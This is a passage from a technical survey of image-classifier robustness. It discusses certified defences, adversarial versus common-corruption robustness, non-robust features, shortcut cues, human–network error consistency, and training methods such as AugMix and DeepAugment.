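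In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the probability from 90 per cent to no less than 75 per cent, and the perturbation must reach length 0.64 before the probability can fall to 50 per cent. When p_B = 1 − p_A, the radius equals the distance given by Ford and colleagues' formula with an error rate of 1 − p_A. That distance is only an estimate of how far away the original network's nearest error lies, but no perturbation shorter than it can change the smoothed classifier's prediction.

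The exact probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph and left at most a 0.1 per cent chance of a false guarantee. Even if every copy gets the same label, the largest radius that this many samples can certify is about 3.8σ. Labelling an image without a guarantee needs only about 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds.

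*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the image. This made certification nearly ten times faster on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and increased certified accuracy, the share of images with a correct label and a guarantee at the chosen radius.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid sampling with *LipNeXt*, a network without convolutions whose output can never change by more than its input does. The gap between class scores therefore gives a safe radius. The next table compares their largest network, with 2 billion parameters, with Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

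| Method | Certified radius (L2) | Certified accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 49 | 67 |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 1 | 37 | 57 |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 3 | 12 | 44 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 0.14 | 41.2 | 57.0 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1 | 22.4 | 41.0 |

At a radius of 1, LipNeXt certifies fewer images than the older smoothing method, but its guarantee is certain, while the smoothing guarantee is only very probable. Both guarantees cover only tiny changes. Changing every pixel value by one step out of 255 already exceeds a radius of 1, and the ImageNet attacks in Bunzel's comparison can change every value by four steps.

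### Fog, blur and compression

Smoothing confirms a close link between Gaussian noise and small worst-case perturbations. But neither the formula nor the bound covers fog or blur, whose changes depend on the image and are not independent from pixel to pixel. Experiments are needed to show whether robustness carries over to them.

Ford and colleagues found that training on noise can help very narrowly. It raised an Inception v3 network's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3 to 67.5 per cent, averaged over the five ImageNet-C severities, when they added the noise directly to the images. When they used the published ImageNet-C files, which JPEG compression had slightly altered, accuracy rose only from 36.6 to 40.3 per cent. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network scored 57 per cent without the compression and 10 per cent with it, although people can hardly see the difference.

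Results conflict on whether adversarial training makes networks more robust to image degradations. Ford and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 76.3 to 80.9 per cent, although accuracy fell under fog and low contrast. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that adversarial training can make networks much less robust to the degradations in ImageNet-C.

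The size of the perturbations in training explains part of the conflict. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that earlier studies had used published networks without adjusting this size. They trained versions of ResNet-18 themselves and tested them on CIFAR-10-C:

| Training | Accuracy on degraded images (%) |
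|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 |
| Adversarial, up to 8/255 per pixel value | 73.8 |
| Adversarial, up to 1/255 per pixel value | 82.7 |
| Adversarial, best L2 limit | 83.4 |
| Gaussian noise on all images | 80.5 |
| Gaussian noise on half of the images | 85.0 |

Adversarial training with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 lowers clean accuracy so much that accuracy on degraded images falls as well. A network chosen for its resistance to attacks is therefore unlikely to be the best one for degraded images. On 100 ImageNet classes, even the best setting raised accuracy only from 47.5 to 48.4 per cent.

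Kireev and colleagues also explain why adding noise to every training image works less well. In high dimensions, almost all noisy copies lie at about the same distance from the clean image, so training lowers the loss at that distance but not necessarily at smaller ones. A network trained only on noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 did best at almost exactly that level and worse with weaker noise. Leaving half of the images clean largely avoids this problem. Adversarial training also avoids it, because it searches the whole region within its distance limit.

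Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent. In their tests with five broad ImageNet classes, robustness carried over from one type of noise to another and from one type of blur to another, but they found no other overlap among the common perturbations they compared. "Independent" is too strong for Gaussian noise, given the measurements by Ford and colleagues. Laugros and colleagues trained with adversarial perturbations that changed pixel values by about 1 to 13 steps out of 255. Most were well above the size that worked best for Kireev and colleagues, which may have hidden a benefit.

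The link between robustness to worst-case noise and robustness to random noise can fail even when the random noise is Gaussian. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network that withstood small perturbations. Under strong Gaussian noise it was 78.2 per cent accurate, compared with 96.9 per cent for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to turn every pixel either black or white, which cancels small changes but makes the decision boundary far from flat.

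### Adversarial errors far from ordinary ones

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, examined where the errors lie. They generated 60 × 60 pixel images of curves and trained a ResNet-34 to recognise whether a curve crosses itself. A list of numbers determines each curve, so they could adjust these numbers gradually until the correct answer changed. This let them estimate how close any image was to the true boundary between the classes, a distance nobody can measure for photographs.

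After training on 66 million images, the network was 98.75 per cent accurate. Its errors were mostly on hard cases, and 53 per cent of them lay very close to the true boundary, compared with 6 per cent of all images. But adversarial pixel changes with an L2 norm of only 0.15 lowered accuracy to 12.86 per cent, and they worked about as well on easy images as on hard ones. When Kindermans and Staats changed the curve itself instead of individual pixels, even the most effective attack left accuracy at 94.8 per cent.

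Adversarial errors can therefore be common even when errors on clean images are rare. Ford and colleagues' argument concerns errors on noisy images, so this does not contradict it. A further experiment by Kindermans and Staats supports it. When they added Gaussian noise to the training images, accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86 to 92.84 per cent. Most of the remaining errors were on hard images, and useful but fragile features may explain the rest.

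Noise training protects photograph classifiers much less. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise of σ = 0.15, and it labelled 99.9 per cent of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5 per cent of the noisy test images. At that error rate, the flat-boundary formula predicts that adversarial errors will remain close to the original images. Kindermans and Staats had far more training data and an exact label for every image, but doubling the width and height of their images still slightly weakened the protection for the same change per pixel.

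The argument holds for Gaussian noise. For typical photographs and standard networks, errors under this noise and under small adversarial perturbations are largely the same weakness, because the same nearly flat decision boundary causes both. The broader claim that making networks robust to attacks will also make them robust to degradations in general does not hold. Fog and low contrast need separate remedies, and whether adversarial training helps with other degradations depends on the images and on the size of the perturbations used in training.

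## What the failures say about generalisation

One common conclusion from these errors is that a network which mislabels a slightly degraded photograph has not learned the object, only surface statistics of its training images. The argument has four premises:

1. The degraded photograph still contains enough information to recognise the object.
2. A classifier that has learned an object recognises it whenever enough information remains.
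3. Networks often fail on such photographs.
4. A classifier that has not learned the object must be using surface statistics instead.

Researchers usually check the first premise by testing people. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports 82,880 answers from people who saw an altered picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "car". *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public collection of similar answers covering 65 combinations of distortion and strength. People did significantly better than chance in 54 of them. In the other 11, the distortion had apparently destroyed too much of the picture, so a network's errors there are weak evidence of what it has learned.

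The second premise is too strong. Distortion significantly changed people's accuracy in 58 of the 65 combinations, yet nobody would infer that they had not learned what dogs and cars are. A fairer standard is whether a network recognises the objects that people recognise in the same pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues made this comparison, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 were about as accurate as people on greyscale and recoloured pictures, slightly less accurate at low contrast, and much less accurate under noise, blur and rotation. The third premise therefore holds for only some degradations.

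The last premise is the weakest because it conflates the alternatives to learning the object. A network might use a cue that only happens to accompany the label in the training images. It might use a pattern that does predict the label but is easily destroyed. Or it might recognise objects well under familiar conditions but not have been trained on images with that degradation.

### Cues that work only under training conditions

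A shortcut is a rule that gives correct labels on the training images but fails when conditions change. Leaf colour was a shortcut for telling maples from oaks, and texture may be one for many other classes.

Networks can also pick up cues that people cannot see. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 visual encoders, networks that convert an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. For each encoder, they trained a simple classifier to work out an image's JPEG settings from these numbers. The six possible settings were all mild, and guessing would be right 17 per cent of the time. On ImageNet, the classifier was right more than 80 per cent of the time with the best encoders, which had learned from pictures and their captions, as CLIP does.

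The encoders also recorded traces of the camera. Ramos and colleagues covered 95 per cent of each photograph to hide nearly all its content, then trained classifiers to identify which of nine manufacturers had made the camera. For every CLIP-style encoder, the classifiers were correct more than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

Such traces can change the label a classifier assigns to an image. Ramos and colleagues classified each ImageNet test image by the labels of the ten training images with the most similar encoder outputs. For sensitive encoders, accuracy rose when only training images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image, and fell when only images of other classes did. When they assigned compression settings at random, accuracy was only slightly lower than when all images had the same setting. The trace therefore affects accuracy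 mainly when it is linked to the class.

A test with real cameras gave a similar result. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used the encoders to match one photograph from each pair to the other. One encoder was almost always right when the wrong candidates came from a different type of camera than the starting photograph, but its success rate fell below 85 per cent when they came from the same type.

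The error comes from a spurious correlation between the class and compression or camera traces. The activations that represent these traces are not spurious, because the traces are in the image. Ramos and colleagues suspect that CLIP-style training preserves the traces because it rarely alters colours or blurs pictures at random. When they added such alterations, the traces became much weaker. But SigLIP, another encoder trained on captions without heavy alterations, also had weaker JPEG traces, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

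Shortcuts explain errors that occur when a cue no longer predicts the class. They explain less well why random noise, which has no link to any class, makes a network label a Persian cat as a chow-chow. Networks may treat the noise itself as evidence for certain classes. Geirhos and colleagues found that ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture with strong noise "bottle", and the number of training images per class did not fully explain such biases.

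### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many of the patterns behind adversarial errors predict the label on new images as well as on the training set, but that a small change to an image can reverse these patterns. This research concerns worst-case perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of

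y · f(x)

is clearly above 0. It is robustly useful if the average of

min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)

is still above 0 when an attacker chooses the worst change δ for every image. A useful feature that fails this second test is "non-robust".

An invented example shows how a pattern can be both useful and fragile. Suppose every image of one class contains a faint checkerboard that raises half of its 3,072 pixel values and lowers the other half by 0.01. Images of a second class contain the reverse pattern. Each value also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An image-sized filter with +1 and −1 in the same checkerboard pattern then gives an average sum of +30.7 for the first class and −30.7 for the second, with a standard deviation of 5.5. The sign of the sum practically always identifies the class correctly, although the checkerboard is too faint for a person to see. Scaled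 as in the definition, the feature has a usefulness of 0.98.

An attacker who changes every value by 0.02 in the harmful direction turns +30.7 into −30.7, so the usefulness becomes −0.98. Random changes of the same size typically move the sum by only 1.1. Blur would erase the checkerboard. This feature is therefore fragile under attack and blur but hardly affected by noise.

#### Training on apparently wrong labels

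To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person:

1. They chose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "dog" for every cat.
2. They changed the pixels slightly until an ordinarily trained network gave the image the target label.
3. They stored the altered image with the target label.
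4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

The table gives accuracy on clean test images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10, 2019 (%) | CIFAR-10, 2026 (%) | Restricted ImageNet, 2019 (%) |
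|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3 | 94.1 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with random target labels | 63.3 | 62.0 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with target labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 33.4 | 64.4 |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule provides stronger evidence than the random labels. If every training picture that looks like a cat is labelled "dog", a network that learned from visible shapes would label clean cats as dogs and score close to zero. The network must instead have learned from the small perturbations, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs. With random labels, the perturbations might have added a little visible evidence for the target class, but Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for only a small amount of accuracy.

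Ilyas and colleagues use the same idea to explain why perturbations transfer between networks. They argue that different networks learn the same fragile features from the same data. They trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often misled the architectures that had learned most from these images. This explanation is compatible with the one from superposition, in which networks arrange their features in similar ways, because both attribute the similarity to the training data.

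#### Perturbations without useful patterns

Some adversarial perturbations contain no useful pattern. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network but not others, and a network trained on images perturbed this way did not learn to classify clean images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and claim only that fragile features are one cause of vulnerability.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how common such "adversarial bugs" are. They trained four more ResNet-50s from different random starting points and measured how much each successful attack on the original network changed the new networks' average output. On their scale, 1 is the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. They regard a value near 0 as a sign that the fault is specific to the original network.

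| Largest change per pixel value | Successful attacks with a value below 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 |
| 3/255 | 39.6 |
| 5/255 | 14.5 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 |

Fragile features thus explain most successful attacks that use larger perturbations, while faults in individual networks explain many that use the smallest. Attacks that exploit these faults are also less stable. When Crawford and colleagues slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured images with perturbations that did not transfer, the network returned to the correct label 86 per cent of the time, whereas ordinary attacks kept their target label 95 per cent of the time.

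Removing fragile features from the training data helps only against weak attacks. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they mainly contained the features an adversarially trained network uses, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. In Crawford and colleagues' version of this test, the new network's accuracy under attacks of up to 3/255 was 42.2 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent after ordinary training on the original images and 83.2 per cent after adversarial training. At 8/255, the new network's accuracy was 2.0 per cent, while the adversarially trained network's was 61.6 per cent. Crawford and colleagues found that the new network had learned fragile features again, apparently because the robust features contain fragile ones.

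#### Whether fragile patterns belong to the object

A pattern can reliably predict the label on new photographs without being part of the object. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network using them would have learned something about the animal, so "surface statistics" would be a poor description of what it learned. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are as useful as natural ones. It argues that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, not just how to assign one set of labels.

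The relabelling experiment does not show how much fragile features contribute to errors on noisy or blurred photographs. The closest evidence for ordinary images comes from Yin and colleagues, who found that a network can recognise objects using only fine detail that people can hardly see and that blur removes.

### Degradations missing from the training data

A network may also fail because its training images did not include the degradation. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by training versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on altered images. Each network trained on a single type of distortion was clearly more accurate than people on that type. So neither the architecture nor the training procedure prevents a network from recognising objects in strong noise.

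Learning to recognise images with one type of noise did not carry over to another. One network was trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and another on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. Each scored close to chance on the other's noise, although the two types look much alike to people. Training on more types of distortion did not solve the problem. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two did well on those they were trained on, but scored only 11 to 14 per cent on the one left out. Guessing gives 6 per cent, and a network trained on the missing noise scored above 70 per cent.

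Other tests found more carry-over. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on Gaussian noise also made a network much more accurate under impulse noise, which is similar to salt-and-pepper noise. The results may differ because Geirhos and colleagues used more difficult images. They converted their pictures to greyscale and reduced the contrast to 30 per cent before adding uniform noise.

#### Similarity between training and test

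Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how much such carry-over depends on the similarity between the augmentations used in training and the degradations tested. Augmentation means adding randomly altered copies of the training images. In a first test, adding shifted and otherwise distorted copies made networks better at classifying images with motion blur, while adding copies with changed colours did not. None of the training images had motion blur, but several shifted copies laid over one another look blurred.

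To put a number on similarity, they describe every alteration t by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a network trained without it, f(t). The distance between an augmentation and a degradation c is then

d = min over sampled alterations a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

Taking the minimum distance means that only the closest training example counts. This fits the finding that a network trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur did well on impulse noise unless almost none of its training images contained it. Mintun and colleagues compared 512 combinations of nine basic alterations on CIFAR-10. For 12 of the 15 types of degradation, a smaller distance went with a lower error rate, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

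They then created a new test set from the ten types of degradation, out of 30 candidates, that were least similar to those in ImageNet-C. The ten include sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns. An ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on the new set (57.7 per cent) as on ImageNet-C (58.1 per cent). The table shows how much each kind of augmentation reduced these error rates.

| Augmentation | Reduction on ImageNet-C (percentage points) | Reduction on the new set (percentage points) |
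|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (an automatically chosen set of edits) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Pictures repainted in other styles | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (several edited versions blended together) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment (pictures distorted by altering another network) | 17.1 | 9.4 |

All five lost part of their benefit on the new set, and Patch Gaussian lost almost all of it. Five networks that owe their robustness mainly to other methods, such as larger training sets, had no consistent rise in errors, so the new set is not simply harder. The gain from repainted pictures fell by two thirds when the degradations changed, which weakens the argument that relying less on texture makes networks robust in general. AugMix, which has greater variety, kept more than half of its gain, so some of what the networks learned was general.

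We can predict that a network will fail on distortions missing from its training data, but this doesn't tell us what the network has learned. It could fail on an unfamiliar type of noise because the noise destroys a shortcut or a fragile pattern it relies on. Direct exposure is also not the only way to become robust, since Geirhos and colleagues point out that their human observers coped with many distortions they had never seen before.

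### Training on images from the web

Training sets of billions of web images already contain most ordinary degradations. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and compressed pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. They argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests networks trained on such data with unfamiliar images. A high score may show that a network generalises well, or only that its training data included similar pictures.

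They therefore designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web, each at five strengths, and applied them to photographs from 16 broad classes. They tested 58 models and collected 11,400 answers from 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The table compares the highest scores in their published results with those of a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet.

| Distortion | Best model (%) | Best person (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
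|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other pictures with matching colours | 53.6 | 58.0 | 28.0 |
| Picture redrawn as short vertical lines | 58.2 | 55.3 | 18.8 |
| Shifted strips and colour channels | 78.2 | 78.7 | 20.8 |
| Checkerboard of brighter and darker squares | 98.6 | 63.4 | 23.4 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 21.2 |
| Overlaid patches of other pictures | 53.4 | 35.7 | 7.0 |

The best single model, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5 per cent. The average person scored 47.0 per cent. The best human scores averaged 55.2 per cent, but this combines results from different people, because each person saw only two of the distortions. A large ConvNeXt trained on web images scored 54.8 per cent, so convolutional networks can come close to the best human scores, although ResNet-50 scored only 19.9 per cent.

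The models clearly outperform people only on the last three distortions. Two of these cover, on average, between 62 and 93 per cent of the object, depending on the strength. Li and colleagues think the models then used the visible background, a shortcut. On the first three, which disrupt the whole picture, people and the best models were about equally accurate. The results for the overlaid shapes and patches also need some caution, because the tables in *LAION-C* are inconsistent about which of the two is harder for models. Either way, the best models beat the best people on both.

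Direct training still made a large difference. When Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on the new distortions, its accuracy on the vertical lines rose from 51.2 to 93.6 per cent. The pictures therefore contained much more usable information than the model had used before.

Broad training data does not protect a model from every mild degradation. In *VLM-RobustBench*, frosted-glass blur at its lowest level reduced the accuracy of models from four families by about 8 percentage points on one set of questions about images. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from enlarging images or warping them elastically. The models did not reliably lose more accuracy on images that looked more damaged.

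### Equal accuracy with different errors

Two observers can be equally accurate and still make their mistakes on different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with error consistency. They first count how often both observers are right or both are wrong. Some agreement arises by chance, and for two independent observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ it is

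expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that is possible:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a network each label 800 of 1,000 pictures correctly. If their errors are independent, the expected share of pictures on which they are both right or both wrong is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent.

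| Pictures that both get wrong | Observed agreement (%) | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 1 |
| 120 | 84 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 68 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |

Accuracy is the same in every row. If κ is 0, knowing that the person failed on a picture does not help predict whether the network will fail on it, so the two are probably using different cues. A high κ does not prove that they use the same cues, because different methods can have the same weaknesses.

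Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks on line drawings, silhouettes and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. People agreed with one another well beyond chance, and the networks agreed with one another even more. Agreement between people and networks was close to chance (κ near zero) for the line drawings and the conflicting pictures. These pictures are altered but not degraded in the usual sense.

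On the LAION-C distortions, κ between people and models was at most about 0.45. Li and colleagues conclude that the newer models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. But a large difference in accuracy also limits κ. If a network is right on 95 per cent of pictures and a person on 60 per cent, κ cannot exceed 0.15, even if the person also fails on every picture the network gets wrong. Comparisons at similar accuracy are therefore more informative.

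In 2026, Xu and colleagues grouped distortions by how much they reduced people's accuracy. Under mild distortions, convolutional networks made errors more like people's than vision transformers did. Under stronger blur and uniform noise, κ between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently similar to people, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

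Xu and colleagues also checked whether people and models chose the same wrong label. Under mild distortions, several models matched a person's wrong label almost as often as another person did, which suggests that some details mislead both people and models. This counts against the idea that networks respond only to statistics that people ignore. Xu and colleagues suggest that shape and texture often indicate the same answer while both remain visible, so a network can give the same answer as people while using different cues. Stronger degradation removes some of these cues and reveals the difference.

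## Training and adapting networks to withstand degradation

Geirhos and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on a single distortion became clearly more accurate than people on that distortion. Many errors on degraded pictures therefore come from a lack of training on such pictures. A developer can include degraded pictures in training, clean each picture before the network classifies it, or adjust a trained network to the pictures it receives. These remedies do not change the design of the filters, unlike DeepCorrect's repair units, Suppress and Diversify, or blurring before sampling. Almost all the evidence for these remedies concerns ordinary degradations, not attacks.

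### Fine-tuning on blurred photographs

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, fine-tuned a VGG-16 already trained on sharp photographs for three more epochs on ImageNet, with many of the images blurred. They simulated defocus with disks of different radii, camera shake with random curved paths, and a moving subject with straight lines. The table gives the share of test images for which the correct label was among the network's top five predictions.

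| Test images | Original network (%) | Tuned on sharp and defocused images (%) | Tuned on sharp and shaken images (%) | Tuned only on the strongest defocus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 16.1 |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.5 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 67.0 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0 | 87.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 80.8 | 88.8 | 60.5 |
| Straight motion, 8 pixels | 83.3 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 28.0 |

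Brief training on blurred images recovered most of the lost accuracy, so those images still contained enough information. Accuracy on sharp images barely fell as long as some of the training images stayed sharp. Training on defocus slightly reduced accuracy on straight motion blur, probably because defocus weakens detail in every direction and straight motion in only one. Training on camera shake, which follows many different paths, improved accuracy on every blur in the table.

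To see where fine-tuning had changed the network, Vasiljevic and colleagues compared which channels were active for a single sharp photograph and its blurred copy. In the early layers, the two patterns differed about as much after fine-tuning as before, but at the last pooling layer they had become similar. Fine-tuning had apparently adapted the later layers to use the responses that remained after blurring, without restoring the ones missing from the early filters.

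Shrinking the image also shrinks the blur, which can improve accuracy without retraining. Under the strongest defocus, the original network's top-five accuracy rose from 22.5 per cent when the shorter side measured 512 pixels to 61.0 per cent at 256 pixels. It fell to 53.3 per cent at 128 pixels because the objects were then much smaller than in training.

### Training for consistent answers

Fine-tuning treats a blurred photograph as one more labelled example. Stability training instead rewards a network for giving a picture and a slightly distorted copy nearly the same output. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, developed it for compression, rescaling and cropping. For an image x with label y and a distorted copy x′, the loss is

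loss = L(f(x), y) + α · D(f(x), f(x′))

where L is the ordinary classification loss, D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and α sets the weight of this second term. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared it with ordinary augmentation on ImageNet pictures. It did as well or better on particular distortions, carried over to more types and strengths that were absent from training, and depended less on finely tuned settings.

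Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, combine a similar loss with much more varied copies:

1. The program draws three chains of one to three random edits, such as rotating or shifting the picture or reducing its number of brightness levels.
2. It applies each chain to the photograph and blends the three results, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. It blends the outcome with the original photograph, again with a random weight.
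4. It repeats these steps to make a second altered copy.
5. The network trains on the label of the original, with a penalty if its predictions for the three pictures disagree.

Suppose a pixel value is 0.5 and the three chains turn it into 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the blend is 0.46. If the original then gets a weight of 0.6 and the blend 0.4, the final value is about 0.48. Blending varies the copies while keeping them close to the original, whereas a long chain of edits alone can make a picture unrecognisable.

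The penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the predicted probabilities and M for their average,

JS = (1/3) × [ KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ], where KL(p‖M) = Σ p ln(p/M)

and the sum runs over the classes. If a network with two classes gives the cat a probability of 0.9 for the original and one copy but 0.3 for the other copy, M is 0.7 for the cat and the penalty is 0.19. If all three predictions agree, it is 0.

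Hendrycks and colleagues excluded from training every edit that resembled a degradation in ImageNet-C, including changes of contrast and brightness. A ResNet-50's mCE still fell from 80.6 to 68.4, and its clean error fell from 23.9 to 22.4 per cent. Their ordinary ResNet-50 scored worse than the usual 76.7, perhaps because of differences in training. Error relative to AlexNet fell for all 15 corruptions, most of all for low contrast (from 79 to 58) and motion blur (from 84 to 66). It remained highest for frosted-glass blur (80) and elastic distortion (79). The mean flip rate on ImageNet-P fell from 57.2 to 37.4.

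Removing parts of the method shows how much each contributes. The errors are for a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with many channels per layer.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Error on CIFAR-100-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain of edits per image | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One chain and the consistency penalty | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Blended chains | 13.1 | 39.8 |
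| Blended chains and the penalty (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

Variety accounts for most of the gain. The penalty adds only two to four percentage points but accounts for most of the extra computation, because the network has to process three versions of every image.

### DeepAugment, larger networks and web images

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduces DeepAugment, which alters training photographs by running them through an image-to-image network, such as one for enlarging pictures, after randomly distorting the network's weights. It draws new distortions from time to time, so the photographs are altered in many ways. DeepAugment alone lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 60.4, and adding AugMix lowered it further to 53.6.

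A larger network or more training data also lowers the score. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) gives figures that can be used to roughly separate the three effects. The Instagram networks were trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram images and then on ImageNet.

| Network | ImageNet only (mCE) | With AugMix and DeepAugment (mCE) | Instagram images first (mCE) |
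|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 53.6 | – |
| ResNeXt-101, a larger network | 66.6 | 44.5 | 51.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, much wider | – | – | 45.7 |

Augmentation lowered the mCE by 22 or 23 points in both networks. Using the larger network lowered it by 9 or 10 points with or without augmentation, so the two gains are almost independent. Training the same ResNeXt-101 on the Instagram images lowered the mCE by a further 15 points, a smaller gain than augmentation achieved with far fewer photographs.

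Part of the augmentation's advantage is specific to ImageNet-C. When Mintun and colleagues tested AugMix with DeepAugment on less familiar distortions, it kept a little over half of its gain. On ImageNet-C itself, multiplying the published scores by AlexNet's error rates shows that augmentation cut ResNet-50's error under Gaussian noise from about 71 to 41 per cent. The augmented network still mislabelled about half of the pictures with frosted-glass blur, snow or zoom blur.

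### Synthetic pictures in borrowed styles

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, add computer-generated pictures to the training set and repaint some of the generated and original pictures in the style of paintings. The repainting works on the feature maps of a VGG-19. For a channel c of the picture and the same channel s of the painting, it calculates

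c′ = σ(s) · (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s)

where μ is the channel's mean and σ its standard deviation. A decoder then turns the altered maps back into an image. The picture keeps its layout but takes on the painting's average activation and contrast in every channel.

The table shows a Wide ResNet's accuracy on degraded images after different kinds of training. TrivialAugment applies a randomly chosen edit to each image, and TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with low-resolution images.

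| Added to ordinary training | CIFAR-100-C (%) | TinyImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.8 | 24.6 |
| Synthetic pictures | 52.0 | 33.7 |
| Repainting | 62.3 | 34.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 65.9 | 39.4 |
| Repainting and TrivialAugment | 70.1 | 44.4 |
| All three | 71.6 | 48.0 |

TrivialAugment, the simplest addition, helped most on its own. Its edits include changes to brightness and contrast, which Hendrycks and colleagues had removed from the same set, so some of its gain may come from resemblance to the test. The full method raised accuracy on the 15 standard distortion types by 23.0 points for CIFAR-100 and 24.6 for TinyImageNet, and on the less familiar distortions from Mintun and colleagues by 15.0 and 13.7 points.

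Results on style augmentation, which repaints training pictures, conflict. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) found no gain from it and attributes this to a lack of altered pictures close to the originals. AugMix produces many such pictures and did well in the same tests. But Siedel and colleagues got their best results on original photographs by repainting them at full strength. They left some of the photographs unpainted, which may have given the network the nearby examples it needed.

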